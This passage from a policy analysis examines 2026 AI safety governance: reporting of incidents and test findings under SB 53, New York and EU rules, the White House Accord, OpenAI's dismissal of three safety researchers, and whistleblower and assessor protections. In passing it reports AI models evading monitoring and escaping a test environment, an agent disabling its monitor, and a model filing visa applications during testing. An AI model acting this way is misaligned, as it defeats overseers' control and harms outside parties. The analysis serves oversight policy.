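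| New York, from 2027 | The office in the Department of Financial Services, on the same condition | Usually within three months | The same |
| EU | The AI Office, in the model report, if the company puts the model on the market | Normally by release | Perhaps in a summary |
| White House Accord | The outside auditor and the board committee, if their work covers it | No fixed deadline | No known duty to publish |

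### The gap between an incident and a finding

A finding is evidence that something could go wrong, and it usually comes before there is an incident to report to an authority, when prevention is still possible. If the agent disables its monitoring in 1.5% of tasks and the company later gives it 100,000 tasks a week, the company should expect about 1,500 monitoring shutdowns a week. Under the state laws, the developer might have to report one of those shutdowns within days but could wait until the next quarterly summary to report the test result that predicted them.

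The exclusion for evaluations has a good purpose. Developers deliberately try to make their models misbehave, sometimes in thousands of automated sessions, and an office that received a report each time they succeeded would soon stop reading the reports. Without the exclusion, a company could also avoid reports by running fewer tests. But the laws provide no separate, faster way to report the few test results that matter most.

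Duball cites a New York Times investigation which found that staff had raised concerns about the security of OpenAI's models months before the company's breach of Hugging Face, and that the company ignored those concerns. Executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. If an authority had received the concerns, it might have asked OpenAI to strengthen its test environment before the models escaped from it.

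Even the breach fits SB 53's definition of an incident poorly. It caused no known deaths or injuries. The models evaded OpenAI's monitoring, but lawyers could dispute whether they used deception, whether the test was designed to elicit evasion, and whether the escape demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI disclosed the breach, but a less open company might have found a legal reason to stay silent.

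Starting in 2027, California will publish annual reports with anonymised totals of the incidents its offices have reviewed, and New York will do the same from 2028. These reports could show whether incidents are becoming more common, but they will leave out trade secrets, security details and test findings that never led to an incident.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI.

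Each company that signed the voluntary pact promised "robust internal controls" and an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls work. A committee of the company's board would evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The controls should ensure that models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

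The White House announced no penalty for breaking these promises. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. He also argued that the companies themselves would be at stake if something went wrong. That threat is most effective after a public disaster and much less so when an auditor reports a weakness and the board ignores it, because the published accounts of the accord mention no duty to show audit reports to the public, the government or the other signatories. Without those reports, the companies can hardly check whether their rivals are keeping their promises.

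Shri Narayanan, a professor of engineering at the University of Southern California, told NPR that the accord tries to balance regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. NPR notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that reducing the risks will require legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. The accord says that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

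#### What the companies have done since

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) describe what they agreed.

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It will also announce a timetable for its technical controls.
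- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same day, it will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

The dates make it easier to check whether companies follow the accord, for example by having an auditor in place on 1 January. But Stan points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month before the committee's target date, but Brundage and colleagues expect even a limited assessment to take between a few weeks and a few months. Some committees may therefore review compliance without an outside report.

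The companies will also hire their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old rules. OpenAI counts its pilots towards its commitments under the accord, but it isn't clear that they amount to an audit of its controls, since the METR and Goodfire pilots have narrower aims.

#### The oversight committee

On the day of the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The Straits Times reported that he was considering such a board, with no members named. Within a week, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It would also include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

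The Force adopted a charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications while being tested, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

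It is unclear whether the Force is the committee Trump had in mind. It is a poor substitute for an independent board because its known leaders are senior members of the administration. They answer to a president who promised on the day of the signing never to "stifle the growth" of AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the accord, and Anna Brockman together gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. These ties are a reason not to make the Force the only body that receives findings, though they don't show that it would hide one.

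### Whether disclosure discourages testing

Companies have reasonable objections to publishing every finding. A report that explains exactly how a model evaded its safeguards could help criminals, or another model, do the same. A full description of the test may also reveal how the developer trains its models. Confidential reporting to an authority addresses both objections fairly well. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to show internal-use reports only to staff with a specific need to know. When a developer redacts a public document, both state laws require it to describe and justify the redaction, unless doing so would defeat the redaction's purpose. The developer must also keep the original for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the stated reason was honest.

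Disclosure duties could also make testers less candid. An engineer who expects a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer to read a report may write "anomalous logging behaviour" instead of "the model switched off its monitor", or raise the problem only in conversation. The fear of lawsuits is realistic, since OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", as Duball notes. A disclosure rule could protect candour by covering only final results above a set level of severity, so that drafts and early guesses stay private. It could also stop plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but let them prove the underlying facts in other ways. American aviation has a similar arrangement. NASA collects confidential safety reports, and the regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot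 reports it promptly.

The most serious objection is that a developer may decide not to look. Suppose a test costs c and always detects a certain fault, which the model has with probability q. If the developer finds the fault early, it avoids losses of B but pays D for disclosing it, perhaps through a delayed release or a fall in its share price. The test is worth running for the developer only if

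q(B − D) > c

Suppose the chance of a fault is 10%, a test for it costs $1 million and finding it early saves the developer $50 million. Without disclosure, the test's expected benefit is $5 million. The developer stops testing if disclosing a fault would cost it more than $40 million, and a delay to a major release could easily cost that much. If a confidential report costs only $2 million, the expected benefit is still $4.8 million.

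This argument supports confidential reporting, but it doesn't justify having no reporting. The model also assumes that the developer is free not to test. If disclosure would cost $100 million, the developer expects to lose $6 million by testing, so the expected penalty for not testing must exceed $6 million. A $1 million state fine is too small even if the state always catches the developer. The EU's maximum fine for a developer with $10 billion in sales would be $300 million, which would be enough if the chance of paying it were just over 2%.

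The argument also relies more on incentives than on observed cases. Some developers have tested extensively and published embarrassing results, as Anthropic did when it disclosed its missing biological-weapons filter. Companies also test because they want their products to work, and because a fault they miss can be much more expensive after release.

A better rule would have developers report serious findings as well as incidents. Before testing, the developer would file a description of the result that would trigger a report, such as any run in which the model disables its own monitoring. If a test produced that result, the developer would confidentially send the authority the result, the test conditions and its planned response within 15 days. The authority would publish the conclusion when the company released the model, or after 90 days if there was no release, and withhold only details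 that would help an attacker or a competitor. Developers would not be fined for finding a fault if they reported it on time, but would face a large fine for skipping a required test.

In the example, the authority would know about the six shutdowns within 15 days, and the public would learn of them within about three and a half months, even if the developer never released the agent outside the company. The developer would have only modest extra work because it already has the test results. But the authority would also need the power to respond. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services review incident reports and pass them to other officials, but it doesn't let the office order a developer to repair a model or stop using it.

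## Protection for assessors who recommend slowing down

A duty to report findings achieves little if assessors fear for their jobs. Whistleblower laws protect some assessors, but lawmakers wrote most of them for employees who report illegal conduct by their employer, and an assessor who recommends delaying a model often has no illegal conduct to report.

### Why a warning is harder to protect than a report of lawbreaking

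Suppose an assessor sees a 10% chance that the next training run will produce a model the developer can't control. Unlike an accountant who finds forged invoices, the assessor can't point to something that has already happened, and the run may be legal. If the estimate is right and the developer goes ahead, there is a 90% chance that all goes well and the assessor looks like an alarmist. But if ten developers ignored accurate warnings of this kind, and the risks were independent, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one of them lost control of a model. The assessor's protection therefore has to depend on whether the reasoning was sound at the time, not on what happens afterwards.

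An outsider would need test results and other records, which are usually confidential, to judge an assessor's reasons for recommending a slowdown. An assessor who gives outsiders only the conclusion is easy to ignore, but disclosing the evidence may give the developer a lawful reason to fire them. A manager can also punish an assessor more discreetly for a warning than for reporting fraud, by calling the warning poor judgement.

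In a 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). It is difficult to decide when a process has failed. If managers consider a warning carefully and reject it, the person who gave it may still believe that the managers ignored it.

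### The dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety staff members, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on the 2025 paper on monitoring chains of thought, and both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, and Wang was a program manager, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

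On 1 September a news site published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved performance but made its reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. Later that month, OpenAI's security team called three safety researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on the encrypted messaging app Signal.

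OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. OpenAI reportedly found that their chats with Greenblatt were set to delete messages automatically. Redwood had investigated the Hugging Face breach with METR, so some contact between its staff and OpenAI's was to be expected, but that doesn't show what these chats were about.

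The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). It didn't say what the information was or which outside safety organisation had received it.

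#### The researchers' denial

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking to the news site or having any contact with outsiders that went beyond their jobs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they argued the company was making up its rules for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time", and that Korbak believed he was following them. Balesni said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

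They gave different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, and had told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

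#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had disclosed, according to AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). The company also told journalists of a "pattern of misconduct" beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. An internal memo praised the researchers' work and denied retaliation. But OpenAI didn't answer directly when TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken, according to Bot Mutiny.

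#### What nobody has established

OpenAI hasn't publicly identified the information, and no outside review of the evidence was known when Bot Mutiny summarised the dispute on 11 October. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people use them for privacy. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a rule but be fired mainly for being a nuisance.

The rules in force at the time and the company's treatment of other employees would help test OpenAI's explanation. It would look weak if 40 employees had contacted outside researchers in the same way and OpenAI had fired only the three who had campaigned on safety, but strong if OpenAI had fired everyone who sent out similar information. All three had posted in September to highlight safety concerns or call for slower development, but that timing alone doesn't show OpenAI's motive.

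OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outsiders. Perhaps some safety researchers disregard the company's rules, or perhaps OpenAI has never clearly distinguished consulting an outside expert from leaking.

The dismissals can discourage other staff even if OpenAI was right. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can stay safe only by avoiding anything that might resemble it, including frank conversations with assessors the company invited in.

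#### Later developments

On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive. They asked what the three people it had fired had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November.

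The lawmakers wanted OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also wanted it to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. According to their letter, OpenAI had already paused those models' training, testing and use of tools. The pause is some evidence that the company could accept slowing down, but weak evidence about why it fired these three people.

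The letter also returned to the staff warnings about poor monitoring of new models during testing, which executives reportedly ignored before the Hugging Face breach. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI didn't mention these warnings when it replied to an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August. Congress can't rely on a developer to pass on its own staff's objections.

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI has not ended its work with METR, which was one of the four assessors in the pilots it announced on 16 November. Apollo later complained of narrow access, which resembles the researchers' other fear, but no public evidence connects the complaint to the dismissals.

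### What three whistleblower laws cover

California's SB 53 includes whistleblower protections alongside its reporting rules. A 2019 European Union directive on whistleblowers protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025 with support from both parties.

| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | Proposed US act |
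|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Applies to AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Still a proposal in spring 2026 |
| Who gets protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff, among others | Current and former employees, independent contractors |
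| Which concerns | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| Who can receive them | The Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | The company's internal channel or public authorities, and the public under certain conditions | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues with power to investigate |
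| Remedy | Court orders against retaliation, legal fees | Compensation and interim relief under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

SB 53 can protect a recommendation to slow down even if the developer is obeying the law, as long as the recommendation warns of a specific and substantial danger. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, so an engineer who reports that an agent switched off its monitoring would have to explain how that could lead to a disaster large enough to meet that definition. A warning that "our research is accelerating too fast" might be too general to qualify.

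The EU's rules protect more people but cover fewer kinds of warning, because the person must reasonably believe that a breach has happened or is likely to happen. A developer that fails to reduce a systemic risk may be breaching the AI Act, so some recommendations to slow down would qualify. The American bill fits such recommendations best because it would cover a failure to respond appropriately to a danger, even if the failure was legal.

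#### Applying the laws to the OpenAI case

Korbak and Balesni probably fall within SB 53's definition of a protected employee, since they worked on monitoring and on the investigation of a major incident. Wang's status is less clear, because it depends on what a program manager on the safety team was responsible for. The law protects what they told their managers, and probably what Balesni told directors, if it concerned a sufficiently serious danger. It doesn't protect disclosures to METR, Redwood or a journalist.

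A court might therefore ask which conversations led to the dismissals. If the researchers showed that a protected warning contributed to OpenAI's decision, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons. If OpenAI fired them only for giving information to an outsider, SB 53 would probably not help them, however important the information was.

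The EU directive has a similar gap, because an outside safety organisation isn't a public authority. It protects a person who goes public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent, but a private Signal chat isn't obviously a public disclosure. Each EU country applies the directive through its own law, which may not cover a dismissal in the United States. The American bill would apply there, but it doesn't list outside assessors as recipients either.

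All three sets of rules are written for employees who take their concerns to a manager or a public body. But frontier developers have begun to rely on private organisations to assess their safety. An employee who reports a hidden test result to the Attorney General has more protection than one who reports it to the assessor the company hired to find such results. Lawmakers could close this gap by making assessors with a formal agreement permitted recipients, at least for information relevant to the assessment.

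Courts are also slow. An employee who wins reinstatement two years after being fired for opposing a model's release returns long after customers began using the model. SB 53 lets an employee ask for a temporary court order in the meantime, which may matter more than the final judgment.

### What company policies add

A company can promise more than the law requires. OpenAI (2026) published a revised Raising Concerns Policy in January. It covers AI safety as well as suspected breaches of law or company policy, so an employee doesn't need to allege a crime. It forbids retaliation and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies such as the California Attorney General's office. Since April 2024, employees have also been able to report anonymously through a 24-hour line.

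The policy still prohibits current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, so it falls short of what the "Right to Warn" letter asked for. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't explain how the ban applies to conversations with outside assessors, a serious omission for staff whose job includes them.

Another weakness is that OpenAI's security team helps handle reported violations. The same team reportedly asked to see the three researchers' phones. OpenAI may keep the two kinds of work separate, but an employee might hesitate to report anything to a department that also looks for leakers. "Certain issues" may go to the board's Audit Committee. SB 53 is stricter about reports of catastrophic danger. It requires a large developer to share them at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses.

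Anthropic took similar steps before OpenAI did, according to The Information. Its safety framework allows anonymous reports, which can protect an employee who calls for a slowdown because the company is skipping one of its own required tests. They do not clearly protect an employee who thinks a rule the company is following is too weak. In the October 2024 version of the framework, Anthropic also promised that non-disparagement agreements, which are contracts not to criticise the company, would not stop people from raising safety concerns.

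Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep shares they had already earned, according to The Information. OpenAI and Anthropic have both lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets, although Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. A company can withdraw a policy it adopted voluntarily, so an employee deciding whether to speak up has reason to want legal protection as well.

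### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's cases

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) was founded in Berlin to support whistleblowers at AI companies. It has reviewed 6 cases in which the whistleblower is publicly known and 16 in which insiders spoke anonymously to journalists.

One of the named cases, Daniel Kokotajlo's, is close to a recommendation to slow down. Worried about OpenAI's approach to advanced AI, he left in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, risking about $2 million in shares, or 85% of his family's wealth at the time. According to AIWI, Lukasz Krupski raised safety concerns at Tesla and won two legal cases but received only about £10,000 and remained unemployed. Shane Jones publicly criticised Microsoft's image generator and still works at the company.

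Most of the six people reported their concerns inside the company first. AIWI found that all six cases had some effect on the company and that two influenced legislation. Three of the six later founded organisations that work on AI accountability.

The anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026. In one, insiders said OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days and had tested earlier versions of models than the ones it released. In another, OpenAI's security team reportedly gave a version of ChatGPT access to employees' emails, documents and Slack messages, and used it to compare them with news stories based on leaks and find out who had seen the information. An anonymous report can therefore still identify its author if only five people knew the facts in it.

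#### Limits of the evidence

These cases can't show how often speaking up works. AIWI found more than 70 cases and published 22, choosing those about AI safety or frontier developers. It used public information, so it couldn't include an employee whose manager suppressed a warning before anyone else heard of it. It also counted public scrutiny as an effect on the company, and nearly every whistleblower who becomes well known causes some, so its method almost guarantees a success rate of 100%.

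Suppose 100 employees raise serious concerns. Managers fix the problems raised by 20 of them, ignore 70 and fire ten, six of whom become famous. A study of the famous six would find that they all had an effect and all lost their jobs. Both results would badly mislead someone deciding whether to speak up.

AIWI didn't ask the companies for their side. OpenAI accounts for six of the anonymous cases and xAI for five, but journalists may watch OpenAI more closely than most of its rivals. AIWI credits Kokotajlo with influencing SB 53 in one text but acknowledges in another that nobody knows the direct link. The cases are better evidence of which kinds of retaliation and reform are possible than of how common they are.

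### Protecting outside organisations

An outside organisation doesn't have a job at the developer to lose, but it can lose access, money or a lawsuit.

Access is the easiest thing for a developer to take away from an assessor, because the developer often needs no reason. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI in September about a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms of METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI reportedly gave them data on only one week of the agents' operation. An assessor that depends on such terms has reason to worry about its next agreement, although the letter doesn't show that OpenAI was retaliating.

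Legal costs can also discourage a small organisation that has done nothing wrong. Goldman (2025) reported that a three-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law had publicly accused OpenAI of intimidation. According to the AIWI review, OpenAI issued subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) against nonprofit critics. A company can have a legitimate need for such evidence in a lawsuit, but three people may have to put much of their work aside to answer a subpoena. When AIWI itself asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, an unnamed company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information.

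#### Fixed terms and limits on termination

A fixed-term contract prevents a developer from ending an assessment as soon as it dislikes a finding. In the earlier model of assessor incentives, an assessor was financially better off reporting honestly only if exposure of a false report would cost it more than $20 million. If the contract guaranteed half of the future work whatever the assessor found, that threshold would fall to $10 million.

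A fixed term is useful only if the developer can't easily cancel it. The contract should list the permitted reasons for cancelling, such as a serious security breach, and let someone neutral decide whether they apply. A developer that suspects an assessor of stealing secrets needs to be able to suspend access the same day, but not to make the suspension permanent on its own.

Even then, the developer can decline to renew the contract, though longer terms and several clients make this less of a threat.

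#### Legal safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue someone, or close their account, for testing a system in good faith under agreed rules. It matters most to assessors who have no official relationship with the developer, since testing a model's defences may break the developer's terms of service. An embedded assessor would also need protection for publishing findings after the agreed redaction process.

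In a contract with an assessor, a developer can only promise not to take legal action itself. If a test accidentally exposes a customer's data, the customer may still sue, and a prosecutor isn't bound by the contract. A law could offer wider protection, but it should still exclude assessors who copy model weights, damage other people's systems or publish instructions for doing so.

The EU directive already offers some of this help. It forbids retaliation against a contractor who reports a breach, and counts cancelling a contract for services as retaliation. SB 53 gives outside assessors no comparable protection, because it covers only a developer's employees. The American bill would protect independent contractors, but an organisation that assesses a model without payment might not count as one.

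#### Escalation and the right to report a refusal

OpenAI's pilot lets Transluce take a dispute to a board committee. A right to go to a regulator as well would help when the board agrees with management. This would be particularly useful when the assessor recommends slowing down, because a regulator could read the confidential evidence without making it public. The assessor would need protection for contacting the regulator at any time, since having to exhaust every internal step first could delay a warning until after the release.

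The right to publish that a developer refused access is probably the least burdensome protection and the hardest to object to. A statement such as "We asked for logs of internal use on 3 November and the company refused" reveals no trade secret. The right also gives the developer a reason to settle the dispute before publication. Apollo used a similar right when it complained about its pilot at OpenAI. The developer can still choose a less outspoken assessor next year, so this right works best together with a fixed term.

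None of these contract terms protects an assessor from its donors, which is another reason to fund assessors through a public levy or multi-year commitments.

### Secrecy and safer channels

Developers have good reasons to restrict what their staff tell outsiders. A rival could save months by learning how a new model works, and a hostile government could use the same information. An investigation of a security breach may involve stolen passwords and another company's private data. Companies with valuable secrets also need to consider the possibility of spying. Police have arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room, though the engineer pleaded not guilty.

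An employee may also misjudge what is safe to share. They might remove every number from a document and think it harmless, when a competitor could still learn a lot from the description of the design. If every employee could decide alone that a safety concern justified disclosure, the company couldn't reliably protect confidential information.

A written agreement for each assessment would remove much of the uncertainty. It would name the people at the assessor who may receive information, list the subjects the developer's employees may discuss, and identify someone who must answer questions about borderline material within a day. The developer could not dismiss employees for talking to the assessor if they followed the agreement, but it could still punish someone who sent the same material to a friend or a rival.

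Staff and assessors should communicate through a secure channel that keeps a record, rather than through disappearing messages on personal phones. The developer could then check whether anyone had shared too much, and an employee accused of leaking could prove what they had sent. Such a record might have helped both OpenAI and the three researchers. But access to it should require a specific suspicion and approval from someone outside management, or employees will assume that their boss reads every conversation.

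An employee who doesn't want to raise a concern with an invited assessor could take it to a public authority, which would receive confidential evidence from anyone who works on a frontier model, including contractors and assessors. The authority would accept a recommendation to slow down even if no one had broken the law. Anyone making such a recommendation would have to explain the danger, show the evidence and say what should change before work resumed. They would keep their protection if they were honestly mistaken, but lose it if they knowingly lied or revealed secrets unrelated to the warning.

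A quick independent review could handle the disputes about dismissal that would remain. Before firing a safety employee for mishandling information, the developer could suspend the person on full pay and show the evidence to a retired judge or another trusted outsider. The reviewer would publish whether the rule was clear, whether the employee broke it and whether the company had treated others the same way, without revealing the confidential information. At salaries of $600,000 a year, suspending three people for a month would cost the company $150,000. OpenAI could still commission such a review of its past dismissals.
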